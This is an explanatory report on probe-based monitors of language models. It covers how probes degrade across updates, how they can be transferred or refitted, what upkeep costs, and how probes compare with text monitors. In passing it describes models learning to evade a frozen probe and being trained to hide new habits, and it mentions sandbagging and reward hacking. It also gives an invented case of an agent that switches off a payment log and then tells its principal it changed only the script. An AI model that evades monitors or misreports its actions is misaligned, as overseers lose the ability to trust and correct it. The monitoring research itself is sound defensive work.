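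Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their fully post-trained versions. Each prompt contained a German text and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. At every layer, Laubrock trained a probe on one version of the model and tested it on the other, in both directions, then compared the results with those of a probe trained and tested on the same version.

Over the tokens of the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position, where the model begins its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. For a probe with a d′ of 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, a loss of 0.15 would reduce the AUROC to 0.90, a loss of 0.7 would reduce it to 0.82, and a loss of 1.9 would leave it barely above 0.5, the level of random guessing.

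The small losses on text are less informative than they seem, because most probes already had the highest d′ that the number of texts allowed on the textbook summaries and newspaper articles. A moderate loss there might not have shown. The short chat messages are a better test because they were harder. The largest loss for any model on those messages was 0.16, so the finding that losses were small holds up.

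Laubrock also standardised each version's activations using that version's own averages and spreads. This removes any shift in the activations before they reach the probe. The experiment therefore tests whether the probe's direction survived fine-tuning, but provides no evidence that an operator could keep the old threshold.

The difference between positions makes sense because the last position has to gather the information used to produce the answer. Post-training changes how a model answers, so it may reorganise the activations at the last position while leaving the way the model processes the text mostly intact.

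Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. Halfway up the network, swapping the states of the text tokens had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping the states that came after the text, however, transferred much or all of the difference between the versions.

Training a new probe would not always solve the problem at the last position. In four of the six model families, probes that Laubrock trained and tested on the final version did worse there, on at least one collection of texts, than equivalent probes did on the base model. In those cases, some of the information had become harder to find and had not just moved.

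### Probes on a model still in training

Pre-training lasts much longer than fine-tuning and gives the activations more time to change. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes from early checkpoints still work on later ones. Given only a problem, their probes predict whether the model will solve it. The problems cover mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge.

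A probe trained on OLMo 3 7B after 200,000 steps had an average AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last checkpoint. On Apertus 8B, the AUROC of a probe trained after 400,000 steps fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the end of pre-training, about 2.2 million steps later. A new probe trained on the final Apertus checkpoint reached 0.786, about 0.04 higher than the old one.

These probes are small transformers that combine activations from every layer, which may be why they kept working. The study couldn't test whether linear probes also keep working, because their average AUROC was only 0.581 even on the checkpoint used to train them. Another design learns adjustments to the model's own weight matrices, and its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.568 on OLMo 3. Liu and colleagues think it failed because it depended on particular weights, while the transformer probes used representations that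 changed more smoothly.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), linear probes fitted to a model still in training were close to guessing within 1,500 further training steps. But the model's activations still contained the information the probes needed. Dingeto recorded activations for the same texts at the earlier and later checkpoints and fitted an affine map between them, which is a matrix multiplication plus a shift. The map needed no labels, and it restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested.

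Rotation alone recovered about half of what the probes had lost. To recover the rest, the map also had to stretch or squeeze some directions relative to others. The cosine formula leaves out this stretching and squeezing because it assumes the clouds of activations stay round and equally wide. Measuring the angle between two safety directions could therefore make an update look less damaging than it was.

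Dingeto trained only small models, including one with 160 million parameters. Such models may change more per step than a large model late in training. But Dingeto also cites a concurrent report of the same drift in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, so size probably doesn't fully explain it. The number of training steps is also a bad measure of how much a model has changed, since Liu's probes kept working for more than a million steps while Dingeto's failed after 1,500.

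### When training changes the model's beliefs

After fine-tuning, a probe can still work on most texts but work less well on the ones that matter. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about an invented AI company and its assistant, to give the models new beliefs and habits. They fitted truth probes to the original models, using true and false statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts, and then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models.

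The probes still did well on ordinary facts. Their AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.98 on Qwen3-14B and to 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B, but did not change on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When a system prompt introduced the model as the invented assistant, AUROC on Qwen fell more, from 0.97 to 0.87.

The second test used statements about whether people, companies, places and objects exist. Some of these entities were real, some came from well-known fiction, and the researchers made up the rest. The synthetic documents weren't meant to teach the model that any of them existed. The probe's AUROC for separating real from unreal entities fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama.

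The drop on Qwen might mean the probe was correctly tracking a change in the model's beliefs. When Qwen was asked directly, the average probability it gave that a made-up entity was real rose from 6% before fine-tuning to about 60% after. For real entities, the average stayed at about 91%.

The probe's average probability, however, fell from 76% to 60% for real entities and rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. If the model's answers reflect its beliefs, at least part of the drop came from the probe becoming less accurate.

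Even the small change on Llama hides a problem for anyone using a fixed threshold. The probe could still rank most real and made-up entities correctly, but the gap between its average probabilities for the two groups shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points.

More training does not always make an old probe worse. Nutter and colleagues trained the models further on conversations that taught them to hide their new habits. After one version of this second stage, the old probe's AUROC on Qwen rose to 0.91, higher than on the model it was fitted to. An evaluator can't assume that a probe will get steadily worse with each update, or that a probe that works on ordinary facts will also work on beliefs that training has changed.

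### What reinforcement learning does to activations

Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make current reasoning models and agents, but there is less evidence on whether old probes still work after it than after other kinds of update. Tsatsos initially included checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning alone. The old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had hardly changed either. The average cosine similarity between the base model's activations and its successor's was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos left the reinforcement learning checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

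In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined such changes in more detail. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a model and its later checkpoints, so that each feature had the same direction in all of them. Most of the experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems.

The changes were small and gradual, and largest near the model's output. The biggest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Training mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps and markers around the answer. Adding those features to the original model reproduced about 80% of the improvement in its score. Much of that improvement came from giving answers in the format the grader expected.

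This suggests that a probe for the content of a request would still work after short training of this kind, especially in an earlier layer, but Du and colleagues did not test a probe. They also found that a longer run of 2,000 steps modestly improved reasoning as well as changing the format. Training an agent for much longer, on many kinds of task, could alter features that matter more for monitoring.

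Training a model to lower a frozen probe's score predictably threatens that probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that the model can learn to evade the probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour, although a newly fitted probe can still detect the property.

### Which updates are still untested?

The table covers probes that researchers applied to a later checkpoint without refitting them.

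| Update | Models tested | Result for the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning and other post-training | 4 to 32 billion parameters | Ranking mostly survives on the text; large losses at the answer position |
| Distillation from a reasoning model | 7 to 32 billion | Ranking survives; more false alarms at the old threshold |
| Further pre-training | 7 and 8 billion, and much smaller models | Small losses for transformer probes; linear probes failed on small models |
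| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents | 14 to 284 billion | Good on ordinary facts; much worse on related ones in one model |
| Short reinforcement learning runs | 7 to 32 billion | No visible loss, but the models barely changed |
| Large reinforcement learning runs on frontier models | None in public | Unknown |

The last row matters most for current systems. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run, and results from models that reinforcement learning barely changed can't show what a run that large does to a probe. OpenAI and other developers may have tested this internally, since they have the checkpoints, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without access.

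The effect of repeated updates is also untested. Two successive 35° rotations could move the safety direction 70° from where it started if both went the same way. By the cosine formula, the old probe would then score about 0.69, compared with 0.93 for a new one. If the second rotation were at right angles to the first, the cosines would multiply, and the old probe would score about 0.84. A small loss after the first update would therefore give an operator little basis for skipping the test after the second.

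Most of these experiments also concern properties of a text that base models learn to represent from reading, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. Post-training has more influence on how a model behaves as an assistant, and Tsatsos cites evidence that the way a model computes a refusal depends on the post-training method. Laubrock cites a more encouraging result for evaluation awareness, in which the base version of one model already represented whether it was being evaluated and fine-tuning on example conversations strengthened this representation. Neither result shows whether an old probe for deception or hidden goals would still work after the training that produced the behaviour.

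All of these successors inherit weights from the model the probe was trained on. If a developer instead trains a new base model from scratch, a method such as the one in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) has to map the old probe onto the new model's activations.

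## What does it take to keep probes working from one model release to the next?

At a new release, a developer can keep the old probe, map it onto the new model's activations, or fit a new one from labelled texts. Keeping the old probe makes sense only if the new model is an update of the old one. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models' activations have the same length, but the numbers in them don't correspond.

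### When can the old probe stay?

The work needed depends on the kind of update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and applied the probes unchanged. Some of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small matrices added to the original weights.

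Quantisation did little harm to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, depending on the method, compared with 43% after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% after LoRA on a quantised model. AUROC was below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, in about one in seven tests after fine-tuning but in none of the 840 tests of quantisation alone.

These losses are larger than most of the losses described earlier for fine-tuned successors. One possible reason is that Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, close to where Laubrock found the largest losses.

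AUROC also understates the damage at strict thresholds. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median drop in AUROC across all updates was only 0.014, but the median drop in the share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate was 12 percentage points.

Some probes need testing sooner than others. Probes for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from ones that merely sound unsafe. Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail. An operator with time to test only 30% of the cases would have found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures by starting with those predicted to be riskiest than by using simpler ways of choosing. Duan recommends using the predictions only to set priorities, because they can't show that a particular probe still works.

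### Rotating the old probe onto a new model

As in Dingeto's experiment, a map fitted to unlabelled texts can make an old probe work again after an update. Duan fitted such maps from the new activations back to the old ones, and they repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, as a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC, but the personal-information probes returned to their original AUROC of about 0.86.

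*Train Once, Transfer Where?* extends the idea to unrelated models. Different models often arrange the same texts in similar patterns, but each pattern is turned a different way. A method called Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation that best lines up the two patterns:

1. Pass the same neutral sentences through both models and record one activation per sentence from each. The researchers used 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and a layer 60% of the way through each network.
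2. Centre the activations by subtracting each model's average.
3. Find the rotation R that brings the old model's centred activations a₁, a₂, … as close as possible to the new model's b₁, b₂, …, by minimising the sum of |R·aᵢ − bᵢ|².
4. Rotate the probe, so that its new weights are R·w.

The third step has an exact solution. Let A and B be matrices with one centred activation per row. The singular value decomposition factorises BᵀA as UΣVᵀ, and the best rotation is R = UVᵀ. Because R leaves out Σ, which contains the stretching, it only turns or reflects the activations.

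In a two-dimensional example, three neutral sentences have the activations (4, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 5) in the old model. Their mean is (3, 3), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (0, 2). In the new model, the same sentences have the activations (6, 2), (6, 0) and (3, 1), with mean (5, 1), which leaves (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). A 90-degree anticlockwise rotation takes (x, y) to (−y, x) and maps each sentence's centred activation in the old model to its centred activation in the new one. The same rotation converts an old-model probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) into a new-model probe with weights (−0.8, 0.6).

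A harmful request might have a centred activation of (3, 4) in the old model, which gives a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. In the new model, its centred activation is (−4, 3). The rotated probe still gives 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, but the old probe gives −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

Real models never match this neatly. Also, the centred activations from 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions, so the map drops any part of the probe that lies outside that span.

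### How well do rotated probes work?

The table compares probes fitted to the new model with probes rotated from another model. The figures are AUROCs for 12 pairings of four Qwen and Gemma models, counting each direction separately.

| Property | What the label describes | Type of probe | New probe | Rotated probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The prompt | Difference of means | 0.98 | 0.98 |
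| Unsafe request, among similar-sounding safe ones | The prompt | Difference of means | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hard mathematics problem | The prompt | Difference of means | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| True statement | The statement | Difference of means | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Sycophancy | What the model does | Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Sycophancy | What the model does | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The researchers measure success by the share of its AUROC above 0.5 that a probe keeps. For example, a probe that falls from 0.90 to 0.86 keeps 0.36/0.40, or 90%. Rotated probes kept between 94% and 99.5% on the three properties of prompts, and about 86% on true statements. Adding Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 brought the total to 30 pairs, and the 18 new pairs gave similar results on these four properties. The researchers tested sycophancy only on the first 12 pairs.

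The simplest methods worked best. On unsafe requests, difference-of-means probes reached 0.97, while rotated logistic probes reached 0.91. Logistic regression can put a lot of weight on directions in which activations vary little, and those directions match poorly between models.

The researchers also tried maps that could stretch the activations. On neutral sentences, these maps predicted the old model's activations from the new model's more accurately than rotation did, but probes carried over less well with them. One of them, ridge regression, shrinks directions that hardly vary in neutral prose, and a probe may rely on those directions. Rotation may not work better than these maps between checkpoints of a single model, since rotation alone recovered only half of the loss in Dingeto's experiment.

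Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred shared "anchor" texts, which avoids fitting a map. A vector from any model then has one number per anchor. Their transferred probes kept between 85% and 99% of above-chance AUROC, depending on the task. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports that rotated difference-of-means probes beat this method by 0.19. But that comparison may underrate the method, because it used neutral sentences as anchors, while Bakker and Louizos took theirs from the task's data.

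### Why labels about behaviour don't carry over

Labels for sycophancy depend on which model receives the prompt, unlike labels for whether a request is harmful. In this experiment, the label recorded whether a particular model changed its answer to match the user's view. If a user insists on a wrong answer, one model may switch to it while another doesn't, so the same prompt has opposite labels for the two models. A probe that has learned which prompts change the old model's answers will be wrong about the new one, even if the rotation is perfect.

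The researchers separated this problem from errors in the rotation. On prompts where the user's view went against both models' usual answers, the two models' labels agreed only 70% of the time. A difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on its own model. When the researchers kept the probe on that model but scored it against the other model's labels, its AUROC fell to 0.80. Rotating the probe onto the other model caused almost no further change in AUROC.

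Logistic probes lost as much again from the rotation and ended at 0.53. The causes were harder to separate over all 300 prompts, which covered only 32 different claims.

Some behavioural probes do transfer. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict which answer a model was about to choose in a multiple-choice quiz, and these still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 after transfer. The probes read the activation just before the answer, so they could probably detect the choice itself rather than predict it from the prompt. Probes that predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct also transferred between most models, but on GPT-OSS-20B they scored 0.52, compared with 0.79 for a probe fitted to that model. An operator therefore needs labels from the new model, if only to check whether a behavioural probe still works.

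### Why refitting is usually better

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* recommends fitting a new probe if the labelled texts are still available, which takes few resources and is usually preferable. A rotated probe did about as well as a new probe trained on at most 4 labelled examples of unsafe requests, 19 of harmful requests, 21 of true statements or 57 of hard mathematics problems, numbers that one person could label in an afternoon. On two of the four tasks, averaging probes rotated from several models did about as well as training a new probe on more than 64 examples.

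Rotation is most useful when the labelled texts have been deleted, can't be reused under privacy rules, or belong to an outside vendor. It can also provide a temporary monitor while the developer fits a new probe.

To use it, the operator must be able to run the old model or have saved its activations for the neutral sentences. Saving 600 vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes only about 5 megabytes, so it is worth doing before retiring any model.

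### One adapter pair per model

A company with ten models would need 90 rotations to map activations between all of them, counting each direction separately. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) instead connects every model to a single shared space, so ten models need ten pairs of adapters. In each pair, an encoder maps the model's activations into the shared space and a decoder maps them back.

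They began with four open models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and trained the adapters, along with two small networks that all the models share, on matching positions in the same texts. The training had three goals:

- An activation should survive the trip into the shared space and back.
- One model's encoder followed by another model's decoder should produce the second model's activation for the same text.
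- Vectors for the same text should lie closer together than vectors for different texts.

Kim and colleagues then froze everything. To add a new model, they trained only its two adapters on unlabelled text, so that its vectors matched the average of the original four models' vectors. The existing models and the probes that work in the shared space stayed the same.

Nine probes, each fitted to the four models' shared vectors to detect one property, had an average AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes fitted to each model separately. On OLMo-2-7B, which was added later, the same probes averaged 0.959 without refitting. Transfer was weakest for the social bias probe, which scored 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on the original models. About 10,000 text positions were enough to connect OLMo well.

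Not every model can join the shared space. Kim and colleagues first checked whether a simple map could match a candidate's activations to those of a Llama model. For each candidate, the map matched either at least 90% of texts correctly or no more than 5%, and they excluded the candidates in the lower group. A developer could run the same check on a new release before relying on the shared space.

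The properties were also easier to detect than their names suggest. The "sycophancy" probe scored a perfect 1.000, but it only had to separate prompts that challenge an answer from ordinary prompts, not predict whether the model would give in. The result therefore doesn't solve the problem of behavioural labels.

### A release checklist

An operator that refits its probes at each release has seven jobs.

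1. **Regenerate behavioural labels.** Have the new model respond to the prompts for every probe that concerns its own conduct, and label the new responses. Labels that describe only the prompt can stay.
2. **Extract activations.** Run the labelled texts through the exact checkpoint that will serve customers, with the same chat format and numerical precision.
3. **Refit.** Compare several designs on held-out texts. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points, but choosing the best start reduced the error rate by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. Going from a basic linear probe to the best design reduced it from 6.4% to 2.5%.
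4. **Recalibrate the threshold on current traffic.** In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 31% of them when the calibration prompts came from another collection. The rate was 27% even for newly fitted probes. With suitable calibration prompts it was 5%, and the rotated probes still caught 81% of unsafe requests.
5. **Test on long contexts.** The basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 14% of short cyberattack requests, but 99% of those buried in long prompts.
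6. **Test after quantisation.** Failures are rare, so a quick check of each quantised version is usually enough.
7. **Record versions.** Store the checkpoint, layer, token position, chat format, probe weights, threshold and calibration data together. Without them, nobody can later reproduce an alarm.

### What would this cost?

Suppose a company releases four checkpoints a year and has five probes, three for requests and two for the model's own behaviour. Each probe has 10,000 labelled examples of 1,000 tokens. Human labour costs $60 an hour, and the model costs $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These round numbers are invented, but they show which steps matter.

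| Step | Work for one checkpoint | People | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behavioural labels | The model writes 20,000 responses of 500 tokens, another model grades them, and people check 1,000 for two minutes each | $2,000 | $130 |
| Activations | Run 50 million tokens through the model | – | $50 |
| Refitting | Fit five linear probes | – | $1 |
| Thresholds | People read 3,000 current conversations for one minute each | $3,000 | $3 |
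| Long contexts | Run 400 texts of 500,000 tokens | – | $200 |
| Quantisation | Repeat the long texts and run 10 million tokens of short ones | – | $210 |
| Records and troubleshooting | 20 hours of an engineer's time | $1,200 | – |
| **Total** | | **$6,200** | **$594** |

The four checkpoints in a year cost about $27,000, and 91% of that is for people's work. The 3,000 conversations are roughly the minimum for 95% confidence in a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, by the same formula that gave 59 cases for a rate of 5%. All five probes can share these conversations, so another probe for a property of requests adds little more than $10 per checkpoint, though another behavioural probe adds over $1,000.

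Rotating the old probes would save only the $51 for activations and refitting, because the thresholds and tests would still need the same work. If the labelled texts are gone, refitting would also require new labels, which would cost $20,000 per probe for 10,000 examples at two minutes each.

Most of the computing cost comes from long texts, even though the company uses them only for testing. Training on 10,000 such texts would cost $5,000 per probe just to run the model. The activations would also be hard to store, because those from a single million-token text take up about 8 gigabytes with the vectors described above. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long contexts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, partly because the activations did not fit in their processors' memory.

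### What have companies learned from using probes?

Google addressed the difficulty of long contexts by improving the probe's design. A basic probe averages its scores over all tokens, which dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Ten tokens that each score 100 add 1 to the average for a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.001 to the average for a million-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They trained it entirely on short texts, yet it missed only 3% of long-context attacks.

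Taking the highest score is risky too, because a long harmless text gives a probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Two of the other designs flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts, while the chosen probe flagged 1.2%.

Kramár and colleagues compared monitors using a combined error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The chosen probe's error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash, which gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error were wide, and the probe was weaker against disguised attacks. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories,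 twice as many as Flash.

Anthropic has tested linear probes to reduce the compute needed for its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for misuse. Kramár and colleagues report that combining such a probe with a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone. They also note that Anthropic's later design, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), uses activations from every layer. Refitting such a probe requires storing far more activations, but a single pass through the model still produces them all.

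The main reason to accept the upkeep of probes is that they cost little to run. In September 2026, Goodfire called using a second language model to look for reward hacking "slow and prohibitively expensive". Its cost figures are for a different task, detecting personal information for the Japanese internet company Rakuten, where it says probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common text-monitor setups with comparable accuracy. These figures come from a company that sells interpretability tools, but Rakuten did go on to deploy the probes.

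The saving from probes depends on traffic. If the imaginary company used a text monitor at $1 per million tokens to check a million conversations a day, it would spend $365,000 a year. Probes that cut this bill even tenfold would easily pay for their upkeep. With 10,000 conversations a day, the text monitor would cost only $3,650 a year, and probes would not be worth the upkeep.

Rakuten's probes use a "sidecar", a separate model that processes the text. Goodfire reports that the probes scored 96%, while the same sidecar scored 51% when asked for a verdict directly. A sidecar can stay the same when the main model changes, so its probes don't need refitting at every release. But like any surrogate, it can't detect anything that exists only in the main model's activations.

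### What upkeep does a text monitor need?

Duan notes that a text monitor is easier to carry over to a new model because it works on text. It still needs testing whenever its own model, its prompt or the monitored model changes.

Replacing the model a monitor runs on can change the monitor's verdicts considerably. Kramár and colleagues gave the same prompt to three Gemini 2.5 models. Flash missed 6% of long-context attacks, Pro missed 13% and Flash Lite missed 55%. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, the false-alarm rates were 14% for Flash, 7% for Pro and 26% for Flash Lite. The results show that a prompt that works with one model may not work with another, although these models differ in size and are not successive versions. An operator who rents the monitor's model through an API may have to switch models when the provider retires it. Before switching, the operator can run stored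 transcripts through both models and compare the verdicts, without running the monitored model again.

A new prompt needs the same test, and rewording doesn't always help. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement. Prompts have the clearest advantage over probes when the rules change. If a company decides to allow a kind of security research that it used to block, it can edit a sentence in the prompt instead of relabeling the affected examples and refitting a probe.

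When the monitored model changes, the monitor's prompt can usually stay the same, but the new model may reason more briefly, use different tools or cheat in ways the prompt doesn't describe. A text classifier trained on examples may also have learned the old model's style, as did the sandbagging detector that Lin and colleagues tested.

| Change | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in the monitored model | Refit, recalibrate and test | Test on the new model's transcripts |
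| Quantisation of the monitored model | Quick check | Quick check |
| New model behind the monitor | Only affects probes on a sidecar | Test the prompt again and reset any threshold |
| New rules about what to flag | Relabel and refit | Edit the prompt and test |
| Longer or different conversations | Recalibrate and test | Test, and reset any threshold |

In the imaginary company's budget, a text monitor would avoid the $51 for activations and refitting, and some of the engineer's time. It would also need fewer behavioural examples, since it uses them only for testing. But people would still have to read current conversations to measure its false alarms, and that reading is the largest item in the probes' budget.

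## Why is a probe score harder to check than a written rationale?

Written rationales make it much easier to check a single alarm, but probes are at least as convenient as text monitors for checking a monitor's overall record.

### One alarm from two monitors

In an invented example, an online shop asks an AI agent to speed up its nightly sales report and to change nothing except the report script. The agent's transcript is 300 lines long. A probe for deception scores it 0.91, above the alarm threshold of 0.80. A text monitor also flags it, with the rationale that the agent switched off the payment log at line 212, then told the shop at line 288 that it had changed only the script.

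| Reviewer's task | Probe score of 0.91 | Rationale citing two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Check that the score is above the threshold and that the same activations give it again | Look up both lines and compare them with the monitor's account |
| Dispute the alarm | Read all 300 lines, or show that the probe often fails on similar transcripts | Look for context that changes the meaning of the two lines |
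| Tell the shop | "This run scored above our limit for deception" | "The agent switched off your payment log and didn't tell you" |

Suppose the reviewer finds that the agent switched the log back on at line 240, which makes its final statement much less misleading. The monitor's rationale left this out, but it was specific enough for the reviewer to find the omission in a few minutes.

The score of 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance that the agent was deceptive, because a probe's training examples usually contain far more deception than real traffic does. If one run in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe flags 80% of those and 1% of honest runs, then 100,000 runs produce 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 7% of the alarms are correct. A text monitor with the same error rates would produce just as many false alarms, but the person reviewing them would know which lines to read.

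A reviewer who has only the score must read the whole transcript to check it. If the reviewer finds evidence of deception there, the probe has been useful. If not, the reviewer can't tell whether the alarm was false or the activations contained evidence of deception that never reached the text. Detecting such hidden evidence is one of the main reasons to use a probe, but the alarms it triggers are the hardest to check.

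The reviewer may also have to tell the shop what to change, and one true reason isn't always enough to do that. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), Arunkumar describes a family that US public housing rules exclude for two reasons: its assets are too high, and it owns a suitable home. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. A family that followed this explanation could reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home.

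Arunkumar tested 20 models on decisions with several possible grounds for refusal. Changing the facts cited in an explanation would have reversed the decision in 23% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Asking for every rule behind a refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve. Arunkumar could calculate what would reverse these decisions because they followed fixed rules. Nobody can do this for a text monitor's judgement about deception, but a monitor can also leave out reasons, so an operator should ask it for every reason for an alarm.

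### Why the sum contains no reasons

A linear probe's score is a sum of terms whose sizes depend on the axes used to describe the activation, so the largest terms don't necessarily explain the score. In the earlier three-number example, the activation (2, 5, 3) produced the terms 4/3, 5/3 and 2, which add up to 5 before the offset. Rotating the axes changes the numbers in both w and h but leaves w·h the same. If the first axis points along w, then w becomes (1, 0, 0), h becomes about (5, 3.6, 0), and the terms become 5, 0 and 0, even though the request, the probe and the score haven't changed.

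The layers of a transformer read from the residual stream and write to it through matrix multiplications, which can use any direction. A concept therefore doesn't have to line up with a single coordinate, and most concepts involve many coordinates at once. A real model does use one particular set of axes, though, and some individual neurons have a clear meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites work that found such neurons with probes limited to one neuron each.

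A term can also be large for reasons unrelated to the property. Tsatsos notes that residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values. If one of them is about 50 for every text, harmful or not, and has a weight of 0.04, it adds about 2 to every score. Subtracting the coordinate's average beforehand would move that 2 into the offset. The score would stay the same, but the term that had looked like the main reason for the alarm would be close to zero.

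Researchers can instead express an activation as a combination of named features. But a name can be too broad or cover several meanings, so *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats automatically generated names as hypotheses to test.

### What can a reviewer inspect instead?

A probe called "deception" detects whatever separated its positive training examples from its negative ones. A reviewer can read a sample of both, check the labels, and look for other differences, such as length, topic or which model wrote the text.

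**Scores for each token.** When a linear probe averages activations over n tokens, its score is also the average of the scores for the individual tokens:

w·(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)]/n

An average score of 2.3 over ten tokens could come from nine tokens that score 1 and one that scores 14. The reviewer can start reading at the token that scores 14, but its position doesn't explain why it scored so high. Attention may have carried the relevant information there from an earlier sentence, so the highest score can fall on a harmless word or a full stop. If the probe was trained only on the last token of each text, its scores on other tokens may mean little.

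A reviewer with access to the model can also edit the transcript and score it again. If replacing the command at line 212 with a harmless one lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.30, that line probably contributed to the alarm. The reviewer can explain this result to the shop, but the edit may have changed the score only by making the transcript unnatural.

To check what a probe detects, the operator can run it on a large sample of ordinary traffic and read the 50 texts with the highest scores. If most of them contain an apology, the probe may be detecting apologies. This check also works when the probe's training examples are no longer available.

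Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, test how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own ability to learn. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the property, including random ones. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels for 450 texts perfectly, even random ones. A perfect score on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the model represents the property. On new texts, a probe trained on random labels should have an AUROC of about 0.5, while a useful probe should stay well above that.

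If a classifier that uses only word counts does as well as the probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that it detects anything deeper than wording. Tsatsos recommends making this comparison for every probe, on at least one set of texts not used to train the probe. A related check, used in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, is to filter out telltale passages before testing.

### Probes that learned phrasing and trigger words

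Several of these checks revealed a serious fault in probes for harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer's activation for the final token of each prompt. The harmful prompts came from public safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions and questions. On new prompts from the same sources, the probes were at least 98% accurate.

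Wang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely a prompt is to be harmful from the words and short phrases it contains. It was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The test was therefore too easy to show whether the probes also relied on words. They may have worked differently, since two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

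The probes missed most harmful prompts from collections they weren't trained on. Seven models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each had two probes trained on different sets of harmful prompts. On two unseen benchmarks, these probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests. Using a larger model didn't help. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught less than 1% of the harmful requests in each benchmark.

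Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of the prompts but keep their structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts to avoid the original phrasing, the false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes were evidently responding to the phrasing of requests in harmful-prompt benchmarks.

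They also responded to alarming words. On XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain such words, they raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the models classified at least 96% of prompts correctly in every collection tested. The probes had failed to use this ability. Probes that read earlier layers or used a small neural network as the classifier had much the same problem.

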